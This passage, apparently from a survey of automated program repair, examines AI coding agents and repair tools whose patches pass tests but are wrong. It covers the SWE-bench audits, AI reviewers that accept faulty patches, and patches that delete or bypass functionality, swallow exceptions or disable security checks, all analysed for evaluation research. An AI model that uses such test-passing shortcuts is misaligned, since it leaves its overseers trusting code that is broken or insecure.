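An earlier audit relied more on human judgement. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches that three agents had produced and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

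They also built PatchDiff, a tool that prompts a language model for a test on which the agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. It found such a test for 260 patches. The researchers judged a sample of 77 of these by hand, using the issue, the reference patch and the test results. They called 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Both teams sorted the errors they found, but into different categories:

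| Audit | Kind of error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS, 100 rejected patches | Wrong logic | 47% |
| | Incomplete fix | 35% |
| | Wrong type of value | 7% |
| | Boundary or off-by-one error | 7% |
| | Other | 4% |
| PatchDiff, 22 wrong patches | Fix breaks other behaviour | 50% |
| | Partial fix | 27% |
| | Unrelated change in behaviour | 14% |
| | Plain coding error | 9% |

In the PatchDiff sample, patches that broke something outnumbered partial fixes by about two to one. The SWE-ABS sample can't confirm this, because "wrong logic" could include either. The methods probably also affect which errors are found. Running a whole test suite finds broken features well, and it exposed half of the 22 wrong patches. The SWE-ABS tests focus on the issue and the code around the fix, where incomplete repairs are easier to find.

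Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, counting none of the undecided ones as wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. More patches were therefore undecided, because it was unclear what the issue required, than were clearly wrong. The SWE-ABS figure of 20% lies between the two estimates, although it comes from different agents and tests.

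### AI reviewers on the same kind of patch

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether AI models, rather than human reviewers, could catch such patches without seeing the reference patch. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 agent-written Django patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models had the issue and the full code, and could run programs and write tests.

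All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The strengthened SWE-ABS tests gave each patch its first label, correct or wrong, and AI agents and the researchers then rechecked the labels. The recheck changed eight labels from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail of the reference patch that the issue didn't specify and one because the test was broken. It also changed three labels from correct to wrong, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

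| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 37 (67%) | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 25 (45%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 36 (65%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 43 (78%) | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 28 (51%) | 4 |

Miss rates at medium effort fell between those at low and high effort. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as the SWE-ABS results suggest for Django, then about 9% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are wrong, compared with 17% of all patches if nobody reviews them.

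A second reviewer would help less than one might hope. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but both rejected the same 22. Together they let 21 through, compared with about 13 expected if their misses had been independent.

Remembering the official fix didn't seem to help either. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce two thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. When its reasoning showed that it was relying on its memory of the fix, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 otherwise. Harder problems could account for some of this difference. Opus may also scrutinize a patch less when it resembles the remembered fix.

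These miss rates can't substitute for human miss rates. Wang and colleagues came closer to human review, but they had the reference patch and a test exposing the difference, and they examined only patches already under suspicion. Wu and colleagues also describe a review for OpenAI in which at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems. The engineers assessed the problems and their tests, so the review gives no miss rate for patches.

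### Errors or disagreements about the requirement

Some of the AI reviewers' misses may not be mistakes. After the experiment, Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge, for each of the 55 wrong patches, whether the issue requires the behaviour that the failing test checks. It answered yes for only 6, no for 32 and "unclear" for 14. The other three patches fail no test, and their labels come from reading the code.

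No person checked these answers, and the model that gave them was also one of the reviewers. But the reviewers' comments are consistent with the objection. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. Those reviewers may have decided that the issue didn't ask for the patch to fix it.

The objection doesn't explain all the misses. Without the 32 patches, 23 remain. At high effort, Opus accepted 8 of them (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%).

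The 32 may also include some real errors. An issue seldom lists everything that should stay the same, so a patch can break a working feature without contradicting the issue. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off, and gave an error about "imaginary coordinates". The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting is off. Ordinary points now work, but the library also accepts points that really have imaginary coordinates, which it should still reject even though the issue doesn't mention them.

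Details missing from the issue matter more when the behaviour is new. In another of their cases, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure because one part, the canvas, couldn't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out, so it is missing when the figure is loaded again. With the reference patch, the program can still access the canvas after loading. The issue's only requirement is that the crash stop, and the researchers left undecided whether the agent's patch is correct.

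As in the Java studies, the reference patch is sometimes wrong. SymPy turns Python tuples into text, and a tuple with one element needs a trailing comma, as in `(1,)`. The reference patch puts a comma at the end of every tuple. For an empty tuple, this produces `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. The agent's patch correctly adds no comma to an empty tuple.

The 25 Django patches with the same flaw are harder to classify. They had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The reference patch writes `str(passwd)` and the 25 patches write `passwd`, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The original test used only a string. Yu, Cao and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. One could object that a password is text and that numbers aren't mentioned in the issue. A reviewer could settle this by checking whether numeric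 passwords worked before the change, which would mean the patches broke something.

Even when they try, test writers have trouble separating what the issue requires from what is specific to the reference patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 problems and had to correct the tests for 53 of them because they demanded behaviour specific to the reference patch. The corrected tests still produced the eight "wrong" labels that Shen and colleagues changed to "correct". The true share of wrong patches among the 11,041 is therefore probably below 19.78%, but it is unclear how far below, since Shen and colleagues looked only at Django and relied on an AI model to read the issues.

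A benchmark has to count each patch as right or wrong, but a reviewer who can't tell what the issue requires can ask the person who wrote the issue.

### What a reader could have noticed

Many of these errors are visible without the reference patch. The AI reviewers wrote 495 reviews of wrong patches, and in 257 of them, just over half, they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They rejected the patch in 146 of those reviews and accepted it in the other 111, as mentioned above.

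Some issues describe a range of inputs that a reviewer can use to test the patch. One issue for the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports a crash when a setting called `min_samples` is a fraction between 0 and 1. An agent's patch corrected only some of the code that uses the setting, so certain fractions still cause an error. Trying several values across the range would have revealed this, as would searching the code for other uses of `min_samples`. When an issue gives only one example, such as the shop's order of 200, the reviewer first has to work out the general rule and then test another case it covers.

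A different clue in the SymPy patch for imaginary coordinates is that it changes when the existing check runs, but not how it works. Its main change is a new line, `if evaluate:`, above the check, although the complaint was that the check gave the wrong answer for ordinary points. A reader who noticed this could ask what else the check was for, and try a point that ought to fail.

Reviewers can catch other errors just by reading the diff closely. One Django patch fixed the faulty line but also repeated a neighbouring line that adds an item to a list, so the list now has duplicates. A SymPy patch catches an exception, `SympifyError`, that the code had not defined. The tests never ran that line, but a reviewer could have checked where the name came from.

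Changes that go beyond the fix are a weaker sign of error than their share of the errors suggests. Wang and colleagues advise paying extra attention to them because they caused 8 of the 22 definite errors in a sample of 77 patches. But 21 of the 77 patches differed from the reference because of an extra change, and 8 of those 21 (38%) were definitely wrong, compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%). With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, and some extra changes make a patch safer.

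The Django password patches give a reader far fewer clues. Neither the issue nor the diff mentions numbers, and `passwd` looks like a string. To find the flaw, a reader would have to know that environment variables accept only strings and consider that a password setting might hold something else, such as a number.

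## Patches that delete or bypass functionality

A repair tool can make a failing test pass by correcting the code that fails or by stopping that code from running. If no other test depends on the code, either patch passes. The shop patch that removed the condition passed this way.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that the only test that uses a feature is often the one that exposes its fault. Safety checks can be just as poorly tested. In libtiff, a library for image files, a check against integer overflow (a number too large for the space reserved for it) was itself faulty. One test triggered the check wrongly, but no test needed it to catch a real overflow. The repair tools removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. Other patches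 eliminated memory errors by never releasing the memory. The program then fails only if it runs out of memory, which may never happen. Qi and colleagues note that human developers use the same method.

### The deletions behind GenProg's results

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi and colleagues went through its patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They began by running the tests again, and most of the patches failed. Many of the original test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and had ignored its output. The researchers then examined the patches that really passed:

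| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Same effect as one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

A patch counts as "one deletion" if it has the same effect as removing a single statement or block, or inserting a single `return` or `exit`. Of the 181 plausible patches, 163 (90%) fit this definition. Some of them looked more complicated, so a reader had to work out that the net effect was a removal.

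Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to find out what the more elaborate searches were contributing. It deletes a statement or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2, and AE had found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. Kali therefore did at least as well as two tools that can write new logic.

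Kali is right when the correct repair is to remove code. Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) give an example from a PHP function that compares parts of two strings, in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*. Kali disabled an `if` statement by adding `&& !(1)` to its condition, which makes the condition always false. The developers' fix deleted the whole statement.

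Better tests eliminated wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the patch evaluation scripts and added a test to expose each wrong GenProg patch, GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none.

### Why the tests accept a removal

Ginelli and colleagues studied such patches on a larger and more varied set of programs. They ran jKali, the Java version of Kali that disabled the chart-drawing method in an earlier example, on 1,918 failed builds (attempts to compile and test a version of a project) from 674 Java projects. Each build had exactly one failing test. jKali produced 129 patches for 52 of the builds, or 2.7%. Earlier studies on smaller collections of bugs had found such patches for 9% to 36% of the bugs.

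Only 2 of the 52 builds got a correct patch. The researchers read the patches for the other 50 to find out why they had passed the tests.

| Why the tests passed | Builds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too weak | 24 | The patch stops a web request from setting its headers, and the test checks only the status code of the reply |
| Flaky test, which passes or fails by chance | 11 | The patch changes code that the failing test never runs |
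| Mistake in the test | 9 | The test expects the wrong speed in a report, and the patch makes all reports count as equal |
| Check that no longer runs | 6 | The test examines a record's priority only if it has one, and the patch removes the priority |

In the speed example, the program was correct, but the test contained a mistaken report. The patch deleted the line `return false` from the function that compares two reports, so any report then matched any other, including the mistaken one. A reviewer who treats the tests as an independent check could easily miss this, because the patch had disabled the comparison the test relied on.

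Superfluous code rarely causes the failure, so removing code is rarely the right repair. Ginelli and colleagues identified the developers' fix for 33 of the 52 builds. The developers corrected the test in 19 of these, changed the program's logic in 8, and removed code or reverted an earlier change in only 6.

Some researchers suggest that developers can still use patches that delete or bypass functionality as hints. If a program passes all its tests without a piece of code, either the code is unnecessary or the tests don't check what it does. A reviewer can't tell which from the deletion and the passing tests alone.

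### Removals that look like additions

An open deletion appears in the diff as removed lines with little or nothing in their place. Other patches have much the same effect but add code. Here are three ways to suppress a call that sends a customer a receipt:

```
return                      # early return
send_receipt(order)

if False:                   # condition that is never true
    send_receipt(order)

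try:                        # swallowed exception
    send_receipt(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

With the first two patches, the program never sends a receipt. With the third, it tries to send one but ignores any exception (an error signal) that the attempt raises. This may be reasonable if a missing receipt shouldn't block a sale, but the program should at least record the failure.

Real examples are rarely this obvious. The Nopol patch described earlier put a loop inside `if (repeat)`, an ordinary-looking condition that is false only for some callers. A tool can also replace a statement with a different one, so the diff shows one line removed and one added, like most small repairs.

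### What AI models do with unwanted code

Current AI models often err in the other direction, by keeping code that developers remove. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from five leading models on SWE-bench Verified with the reference patches. On the 197 problems in the comparison that all five models solved, the models failed to make between 28% and 35% of the developers' deletions. In 29% of all passing patches, the model kept the logic that the developers had removed and added a condition or bypass around it. This share is approximate because an AI model classified the patches.

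In the shop, such a patch might look like this:

```
+    if 100 <= total <= 1000:
+        return total * 0.9
     if total > 1000:
         return total * 0.9
```

The result is clumsy but correct. The pattern becomes an error when the new condition is too narrow or too broad. In the most common form that Ebrahimi and colleagues identified, the new code handles the reported case and the old logic still runs for everything else, so the patch is incomplete if the old logic was wrong for other inputs too. A condition that is too broad disables useful behavior, as in the SymPy patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates.

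The five models date from 2025. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested four newer models on 34 problems in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the reference patch. Of the 86 patches that passed the original tests, 29 still contained code that the developers had removed. The researchers acknowledge that some of these may be valid alternatives, because they checked only whether the code was present, not whether the patched program behaved incorrectly.

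Models can also delete too much. In a separate set of 200 tasks that only required deleting code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% even when told exactly which lines to remove, mostly because it deleted more than those lines or added something.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) warn in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that an agent writing a security patch can stop a crash by cutting off the code that crashes or disabling the feature. Their example is PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because it treated both arguments as text. One possible patch raises an error just before the crash if either argument isn't text. The crash disappears and the existing tests pass, but the patched function also rejects valid calls that combine a number with text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`. The diff shows only a new type check and an error message, which look like careful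 programming.

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 bugs that Le, Shi and Xing collected, but 33 of those 101 patches failed tests that the developers had written for their own fix. Researchers found a similar problem with an older model, GPT-4o. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), they read 31 of its patches for crashes in an operating system's kernel and found 14 that prevented the crash but had little in common with the real fix.

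Neither study counts how many of these patches removed a feature, and a patch can fail the developers' tests for other reasons, such as leaving the bug's cause in place. The evidence on swallowed exceptions is even less direct. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GitClear of 623 million code changes, in which code that masks errors rose by 47% after 2023. That figure isn't limited to bug fixes, and it doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

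### Ninety-five people and five bugs

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports the most detailed experiment on how people respond to such patches. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The crowdworkers had to pass a qualifying task, and 20 of the 23 were developers. No participant knew the programs well.

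The participants had to repair five real Java bugs, four from the JavaScript engine Rhino and one from a mathematics library. For each bug, they received the bug report, the tests and one of three aids: the name of the faulty method, a "high-quality" machine-made patch or a "low-quality" one. Both kinds of patch passed all the tests. The students worked on site for up to two hours and had the same kind of aid for every bug. The engineers and crowdworkers worked online, and their aid varied from bug to bug.

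The experimenters warned all participants that the patches might be wrong and that there were more tests they hadn't seen. Three people then judged each submitted fix, counting it as correct only if it passed the tests and behaved the same way as the developers' fix.

| Aid | Fixes submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) |
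| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) |

Tao and colleagues estimate that a good patch multiplied the odds of a correct fix by 3.5, after adjusting for the bug, the type of participant and their experience. The harm from a bad patch is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in the same analysis (p = 0.09).

The three groups differed in skill, but each did best with high-quality patches and worst with low-quality ones. The engineers' odds of a correct fix were about 2.8 times the students', and the crowdworkers' odds were about 2.5 times the students'. There was no sign that the aids affected one group more than another.

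Experienced participants also did worse when given a low-quality patch. Those with more than the average 4.4 years of Java experience got 60% right with only the method name, 76% with a high-quality patch and 45% with a low-quality one. Less experienced participants got 44% right with only the method name and 74% with a high-quality patch, which nearly closed the gap between the groups.

### How the low-quality patches removed behaviour

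All four low-quality Rhino patches took something away, but only one did so openly. This was the patch for bug 76683, where a loop resets leftover entries in a list and crashes if an entry is missing. The high-quality patch skips missing entries. The low-quality patch empties the loop:

```
  for (int i = num; i < state.parenCount; i++)
  {
-     state.parens[i].length = 0;
  }
```

In bug 114493, the program looks up a string in a table and crashes if the position is invalid. The high-quality patch checks the position first, whereas the low-quality one abandons the lookup altogether:

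```
  if (lhs == undefined) {
-     lhs = strings[getShort(iCode, pc + 1)];
+     lhs = ((Scriptable)lhs).getDefaultValue(null);
  }
```

The next table compares the low-quality patches with the method name alone. The changes in odds come from the regression coefficients that Tao and colleagues report. (The patches for the fifth bug, Math-280, concern a boundary condition and belong to the next section.)

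| Rhino bug | What the low-quality patch does | Change in the odds of a correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| 76683 | Empties the loop | −9% |
| 114493 | Uses a default value instead of the table | −21% |
| 217379 | Writes a number into a list that should receive pieces of text | −83% |
| 192226 | Replaces the search for a function's name with another call | None, as nobody was right with either aid |

The patch that emptied a loop did almost no harm. Tao and colleagues suggest this may be because the deletion looked suspiciously simple. One participant with a low-quality patch wrote that it "looked like it deleted the block of code".

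The largest drop was on bug 217379, which participants had rated the easiest of the five. The repair is a routine check for a missing value, and participants given only the method name did better than those given either patch. Bug 192226 was the hardest. With the high-quality patch, 70% of the submitted fixes were correct, and without it none were. Each bug had about 22 fixes per aid, so much of the difference between bugs could be due to chance.

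The participants wrote fixes rather than accepting or rejecting patches, so their error rates don't measure how often reviewers miss a bad patch. Of the fixes written with a low-quality patch, 67% were wrong, but so were 52% of those written with only the method name. Some participants may have rejected the bad patch and then failed to find the right repair themselves. Participants don't seem to have simply copied the low-quality patches, since they took about as long with one (16.3 minutes on average) as with only the method name (17.3 minutes).

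### Patches that look right to outsiders

The labels "high-quality" and "low-quality" were based on an earlier survey. *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2013) introduced PAR, a repair tool that applies templates based on common human fixes. The survey in that paper asked 17 students and 68 developers to rank three unlabelled patches for each of the five bugs, one each from GenProg, PAR and the human developers. For each bug, Tao and colleagues called the better-ranked machine-made patch, always PAR's, high-quality and the other low-quality.

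Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objects that none of the raters had worked on the programs in question. To judge a patch, they would have had to understand the bug report, trace how the fault led to the failure and consider side effects, all in unfamiliar code. He thinks this is hardly possible in, say, half an hour per bug, and that the raters therefore judged whether the code "looks good" instead. He adds that machine-made repairs may be right even if they look strange.

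This is a serious objection to using the rankings as a measure of quality, but they still help show what reviewers miss, because they show which wrong patches look wrong to an outsider. The emptied loop clearly looked wrong to the students and developers, who gave it average scores of 2.80 and 2.85 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). This was the developers' worst score for any patch.

The patch that replaced the table lookup never fetches the string that the program needs, yet developers preferred it to PAR's patch, with an average rank of 2.00 against 2.40. Students ranked it last, at 2.67 against 1.33 for PAR's. Kim and colleagues think that assigning a default value to an undefined variable may have seemed sensible to the developers. If so, they had a reason to accept this patch that they would not have for an empty loop.

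Kim and colleagues also asked 168 people to compare machine-made patches with the human ones for a wider set of bugs. The participants found GenProg's patch acceptable in 108 of 344 comparisons (31%). They may have missed errors in many of those patches, but as Qi and colleagues point out, the study doesn't appear to have checked which patches were correct.

### Is an open deletion easier to notice?

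Reviewers probably distrust an obvious deletion more than a disguised one, but the direct evidence comes from one patch. In both the rankings and the debugging experiment, people seemed to distrust the emptied loop more than the disguised removal in bug 114493. However, an empty loop looks unfinished. If the tool had deleted the whole loop, the diff might have looked like a clean-up of old code. Students also judged some of jKali's patches in an experiment discussed with the security fixes.

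The bug report can also make a deletion look justified. If a user reports that libtiff's overflow check stops the program when it shouldn't, a patch that removes the check fixes the reported problem. A reviewer will object only if they think of the dangerous files the check was meant to stop, which the user had no reason to mention.

Fry, Landau and Weimer asked developers questions about maintaining code patched by GenProg. They found that the machine-made patches, when accompanied by generated documentation, were at least as easy to maintain as human ones. As far as the published results show, no participant remarked that the patches were wrong. Qi and colleagues later criticized the study harshly, questioning the value of a human evaluation that doesn't expose "the obvious incorrectness of the patches". But the participants were answering questions about maintenance, so some could have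 noticed the errors without reporting them. Shorter code is also often easier to maintain, even when the missing part was necessary.

When a patch removes or bypasses a line, reviewers benefit most from finding out what that line did for inputs other than the one in the bug report. They may learn this from the code's callers and the line's history, but not from rerunning the tests, which have already passed without the line.

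## Changed conditions and boundary cases

A repair can leave a piece of code unchanged but alter when it runs. *Nopol* (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of seven Java projects in which up to 18.6% of bug fixes changed the condition of an `if` statement. A tool that searches for a new condition usually finds many that pass the tests, and a wrong one can look as natural as the right one.

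### How Nopol builds a condition

Nopol, the tool behind several of the earlier examples, repairs only conditions. It either replaces the condition of an existing `if` or puts a new `if` around a statement that used to run every time. It tries suspicious statements one by one, in three steps.

1. Nopol runs the failing test with the condition forced to true, and again with it forced to false. If the test passes in one of these runs, the new condition has to produce that value in that test. For a statement without an `if`, Nopol skips the statement and checks whether the test then passes. A test may reach the same condition several times. Three visits would allow eight combinations of true and false, so Nopol forces the same value on every visit.
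2. Nopol runs all the tests and records the values of the variables at that point in the program. In the tests that already pass, the condition should keep giving the result it gives now.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints, looks for an expression that gives the required result for every recorded set of values.

Changing a condition can repair a bug correctly. A Java function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers used `u * v == 0` to check whether either number was zero. The check is mathematically valid, but a large product can overflow. If both numbers are 65,536, the product wraps round to 0, and the function returns 131,072 instead of 65,536. Nopol correctly replaced the condition with `u == 0 || v == 0`.

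Nopol's solver only has to match the recorded values. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) ran Nopol and two other tools on 224 bugs. Nopol found patches for 35 of them. The researchers judged 5 correct and 25 incorrect, and couldn't decide about the other 5. They describe how a tool can fit a patch to the test data. For example, if the failing test uses a 2 × 2 matrix, the patch may work only for matrices of that size.

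### How ACS chooses among conditions

*Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents ACS, a tool that tries to pick the most likely condition instead of any that fits. The paper's main example is a function that calculates the least common multiple of `a` and `b` and stores it in `lcm`. The result should never be negative. But Java's lowest `int`, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart of that type, so taking its absolute value returns the same negative number. The function should raise an error in this case.

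Two tests reach the code. With inputs 1 and 50, the function should return 50. With the lowest number and 1, it should raise the error. Here are three conditions for raising it, with a third pair of inputs that neither test uses:

| Condition | 1 and 50 | Lowest number and 1 | 3 and 1 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b == 1` | no error | error | error (wrong) |
| `lcm != 50` | no error | error | error (wrong) |
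| `lcm == Integer.MIN_VALUE` | no error | error | no error |

ACS first ranks the variables. It ranks `lcm` above `a` and `b` because the program calculates `lcm` from them, and programmers tend to test the value they have just calculated. If the function's documentation mentions a variable when describing an error, ACS uses only that variable in the error's condition. It then searches other projects on GitHub for conditions on variables with similar names and types, and tries the most common comparisons first. It never tries `!=`, because a programmer is unlikely to have overlooked every value but one.

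ACS produced patches for 23 of the same 224 bugs, and its developers judged 17 of those patches (74%) correct. ACS is therefore much more selective than Nopol.

Searching other projects works best for conventions that many programs share. For example, 20! is the largest factorial that fits in a 64-bit number, so functions that calculate factorials often check whether the input is below 21. The threshold of 100 is specific to the shop. Programmers probably compare totals with zero more often than with 100, so ACS might change the shop's condition to `total > 1000 || total > 0`. This passes both original tests but gives every order the discount.

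Ranking may also make the remaining errors harder to see, because a tool that ranks conditions higher when they resemble ordinary code will tend to produce wrong patches that look ordinary too.

### One value apart

Even with an extra test at 50, the shop's tests don't separate the correct condition from the shifted boundary. On this number line (not to scale), `*` marks a tested total and `o` an untested one:

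```
order total       50          100         200         2000
              ----*-----------o-----------*-----------*---->
total >= 100      no          yes         yes         yes
total > 100       no          no          yes         yes
```

If totals are whole numbers, the two conditions differ only at 100, so tests at any other total would pass with either one. A test at a random total between 1 and 2,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the error, whereas a person who knows the rule can test 100 directly.

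### A new condition equivalent to the old one

The debugging experiment by Tao and colleagues included a boundary fault, Math-280, from a Java mathematics library. The method `bracket` looks for two points between which a function crosses zero, and `fa` and `fb` hold the function's values at those points. If their product is negative, the values have opposite signs and the search has succeeded. If it is positive, the method should raise an error. If it is zero, the function is already zero at one of the points, so the method should finish normally, but the faulty code raises the error.

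```
Faulty:    if (fa * fb >= 0.0)
Patch:     if (fa * fb > 0.0 || fa * fb >= 0.0)
Needed:    if (fa * fb > 0.0)
```

The patch looks like a refinement, with a stricter comparison added to the old one. But every number above zero is also at least zero, so the added half makes no difference:

| Product | Faulty code | Patch | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | no error | no error | no error |
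| Zero | error | error | no error |
| Positive | error | error | error |

The printed patch could not have made the failing test pass. Yet Tao and colleagues write that all ten machine-made patches in their experiment passed the tests, a claim they take from the earlier paper by Kim and colleagues. There may be a misprint, or the excerpt may leave out another change. Otherwise, the claim is wrong for this patch.

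Tao and colleagues list the patch as "high-quality" because people had ranked it above the alternative, which replaced the comparison with a check for a missing function. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) that the high-quality patches were correct for only three of the five bugs. They don't name the two exceptions, but the printed Math-280 patch would have to be one.

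This patch still seems to have helped participants. Based on the regression coefficients that Tao and colleagues report, the odds of a correct fix were about 1.5 times as high with it as with only the name of the faulty method. For bug 114493, where the high-quality patch checks the position before looking up a string, they were about 6.4 times as high. These estimates are based on small numbers, but a patch that does nothing could plausibly help here, because it points to the faulty line and its first half is the correct condition.

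A reader can find the error by substituting zero into both halves of the condition. Reading the condition only for its general sense is less likely to reveal the error, because both comparisons look relevant to the complaint.

### A stopwatch with two sensible conditions

The other patch is for the stopwatch in Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Gernhardt's bug report, *StopWatch*, describes a watch that runs for 1 second, pauses for 2, runs for 3 and pauses for 9 before the program stops it. The watch should show 4 seconds, but it shows 13 because `stop()` always records the current time as the stop time, which adds the final pause to the total.

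Both the developers and Nopol put a condition in front of the line that records the time. Here are the two versions together:

```
+ if (runningState == STATE_RUNNING)     <- reference
+ if (-1 == stopTime)                    <- Nopol
      stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

The value −1 means the watch has no stop time stored, so Nopol's patch records the time if there is no stop time yet, while the reference patch records it if the watch is running. Both rules sound reasonable, and both fix the reported problem, because a paused watch isn't running and already has a stop time.

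Martinez and colleagues labelled Nopol's patch correct. The professional developers whom Le and colleagues recruited could see the reference patch and judged Nopol's incorrect. Le and colleagues print Nopol's patch as an example of such a disagreement but don't give an input on which it behaves differently from the reference patch.

The source code of a later release, by the Apache Software Foundation (2011), makes it possible to find one. The method `split()` takes an intermediate time, like a lap time, while the watch keeps running. It stores that time in `stopTime`. There are then three situations in which a program might normally call `stop()`:

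| Watch before `stop()` | `stopTime` | Reference patch | Nopol's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | −1 | records current time | records current time |
| Paused | time of the pause | keeps stored time | keeps stored time |
| Running after a split | time of the split | records current time | keeps stored time |

Suppose a program starts the watch, takes a split after 1 second and stops the watch 2 seconds later. The total is 3 seconds with the reference patch but 1 second with Nopol's patch. The faulty version got this right because it always recorded the current time. Nopol's patch therefore fixes one sequence of calls but breaks this one.

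The library's tests evidently didn't include the broken sequence, or the patch would have failed them. A later test for `split()`, which Tabnine reproduces on its website, doesn't include it either. That test calls `unsplit()`, which sets `stopTime` back to −1, before it calls `stop()`, so the two patches do the same thing.

The developers' verdict seems right. The documentation says that, for a stopped watch, `getTime()` returns the time between start and stop. It also says that `unsplit()` removes the effect of a split and that the other options are then available again, which could mean that a program has to call `unsplit()` before `stop()`. But the class raises errors for several forbidden sequences of calls, and calling `stop()` after a split without first calling `unsplit()` isn't one of them.

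However, the reference patch gives the wrong split time after the same sequence. A program can still read the split time at that point, and it should be 1 second. The reference patch returns 3 seconds because `stop()` has overwritten the stored value, while Nopol's patch returns 1. A single variable holds both times, so neither patch's condition can make both correct.

### Five patches for the same line

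Cambronero and colleagues tested whether people can choose the right condition from several. They recruited 12 doctoral students in computer science at MIT, all with at least four years of programming experience and at least one year of C or C++. Each student had to repair two real bugs in unfamiliar C programs.

Six students were told which line contained the fault in each of the two bugs. The other six received five patches for each bug. All five changed the faulty line and passed the tests, and only one was correct. The instructions warned that patches could pass the tests and still be wrong, but didn't say that each set included a correct one. Eight students had 80 minutes for both bugs, and four had 45.

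One bug was a shifted boundary in libtiff, the image library mentioned earlier. The code applied a correction to some images with more than one strip (a horizontal section of the image), when it should have required more than two. The correct machine-made patch kept the old comparison and added an exception:

```
nstrips > 1 && ... && !(nstrips == 2)
```

For whole numbers, this is equivalent to `nstrips > 2`. It looks clumsier than the Math-280 patch, but it is correct. Two of the wrong patches disabled the correction entirely, and the other two made it depend on variables that seem unrelated.

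The other bug was in PHP's substring comparison function, which Kali had repaired by disabling an `if`. Disabling it was again the right answer. One of the wrong patches instead added `!(ht == 4)` to the condition. One student searched the whole source file for `ht` to find out how it related to the problem.

The students with patches did no better than those with only the line. Both groups submitted roughly the same number of correct fixes, and the difference in time to a first submission was negligible. The 12 submissions from the students with patches break down as follows:

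| Time for both bugs | Supplied patch, unchanged | Supplied patch, modified | Own fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the students who used a supplied patch chose a wrong one. Cambronero and colleagues don't say how many of the seven unchanged patches were correct, so the exact miss rate is unknown. Choosing at random would have given one or two correct patches out of seven. In five submissions, the student kept the first patch they selected, without trying another or editing it.

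Screen recordings show that the students spent, on average, 21% of the time available for each bug looking at the patches and 7.5% searching for the variables that the patches used. They spent most of the rest on the original code, the tests and the background information. Some put patches side by side, and others switched between files.

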